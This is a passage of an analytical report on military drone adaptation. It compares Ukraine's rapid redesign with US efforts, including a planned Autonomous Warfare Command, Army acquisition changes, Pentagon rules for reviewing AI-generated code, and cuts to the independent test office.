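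Errors are harder still to trace, because the ministry's announcements list new models and successful trials but not withdrawn models or mistaken drone strikes on friendly troops and civilians. The funding rule could make this worse. If most of the money depends on recorded battlefield success, units have a strong reason to log hits but little reason to log doubtful ones. The same digital systems could record both with little extra equipment, since the force already analyses so much combat data.

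### Why the United States cannot simply copy Ukraine

According to Columbia SIPA, a basic obstacle to rapid redesign in the United States is that rules on classified information do not allow soldiers to report on their equipment from personal phones, as Ukrainian soldiers do. Money is an obstacle in Ukraine, where 60 per cent of manufacturing capacity stood idle in 2025 for lack of contracts, so more factories would not have produced more drones.

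Testing is slow as well. *Closing the Loop* reports that American manufacturers can wait months for time on a test range, then months more to return with an improved version. In its study of the Geran, CSIS concludes that the United States is not yet organised to match Russia's pace, even though it has fielded a similar drone.

It is not obvious that other countries should copy Ukraine's rapid redesign. Berthelsen and Hartmann warn that the costs may be too high for a state that is not fighting for its existence, and that widespread improvisation makes it difficult for allies to use each other's systems. An American unit in peacetime also has time for tests that a Ukrainian unit under attack would have to skip.

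### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. According to a memorandum that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon plans to recommend a commander to the president by 7 January and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027.

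A single command could buy in larger quantities, pool fault reports from all the services, and stop them from solving the same problem separately. However, Shipovich attributes Ukraine's success to its decentralised approach, and a four-star headquarters would be far removed from the soldiers who report problems. Ukraine's example is inconclusive because the country has both a separate drone branch and units that buy for themselves.

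The command needs legislation, and officials are due to consult Congress about its powers by the end of December. According to the memorandum, if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the authority he already has. That would avoid a delay but let the command begin work before legislators had decided what checks to place on it.

The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers adaptation, cost and "persistent combat power", but does not mention testing or human control. Other offices can keep those duties if the new command must wait for their answer before it sends a changed drone to units. The command is still only a plan, so there are no results to assess.

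### Faster buying in the Army

A new U.S. Army command plans to streamline how it acquires equipment for autonomous warfare (Myers, 2026, *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*). Columbia SIPA also mentions an Army drone marketplace among the services' attempts to change how they buy.

Quicker purchasing would help units whose equipment is out of date before the contract is signed. It does little about the wait for test ranges, and could lengthen it if more products arrive at once. It could also leave the Army with too wide a variety of drones, a problem Ukraine is now trying to reduce. The Army could avoid some of this by requiring sellers to supply test data and fault logs with each drone, while it can still choose between them. In early December the plans were about two months old, and it was too early to tell whether drones were reaching soldiers any sooner.

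### AI-written software

The Pentagon is trying to speed up redesign partly by writing software faster. Its instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September, encourages Pentagon organisations to use AI for the work, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The instruction requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and put it through the same review and security tests as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and teams must keep a record of the AI models and important datasets they used.

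If AI can draft a fix for a fielded drone in an hour, engineers can spend more of an eight-day response on testing. The record of models and datasets would also help investigators trace a fault to its source.

The weak point is the person who approves the changes. A reviewer with six hours a day can give 12 changes half an hour each. If AI raises the number to 60, each gets six minutes. The reviewer is then like the operator with four drones, and may start approving changes without reading them carefully. The instruction makes developers fully accountable for AI-generated code, which gives them a reason to be careful but no extra time. A project could limit how many safety-critical changes one person may approve in a day, and delay the rest.

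Reading code is also of limited use for a component that has learned its behaviour from data. Retraining the drone's recognition model, for example, may not change any code. The instruction partly addresses this by requiring organisations to set performance benchmarks for AI-enabled capabilities, meet them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. These checks can reveal a dangerous new mistake only if the benchmarks test for it. The instruction has been in force for three months, so it has had little time to affect fielded weapons.

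### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025, while these efforts were taking shape, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that checks their results to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Congress created the office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to oversee realistic tests independently of the people who develop weapons.

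Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services have their own test organisations, and a second layer of review can cause delays. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

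It is unclear how much time cutting the office's staff saves. The office oversees tests that the services mostly carry out themselves, so a smaller staff does not free a test range or shorten a trial. The cut may remove some requests for further evidence, but the benefit depends on how many of those requests would have found a fault. The harm from a missed fault would appear later than any time saved, only after units had used the weapon, perhaps for years.

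Ukrainian units learn within days whether a new drone flies, resists jamming and hits its target, because they use it in combat. American units that are not at war lack this evidence, so they depend more on testers who have no stake in the results.
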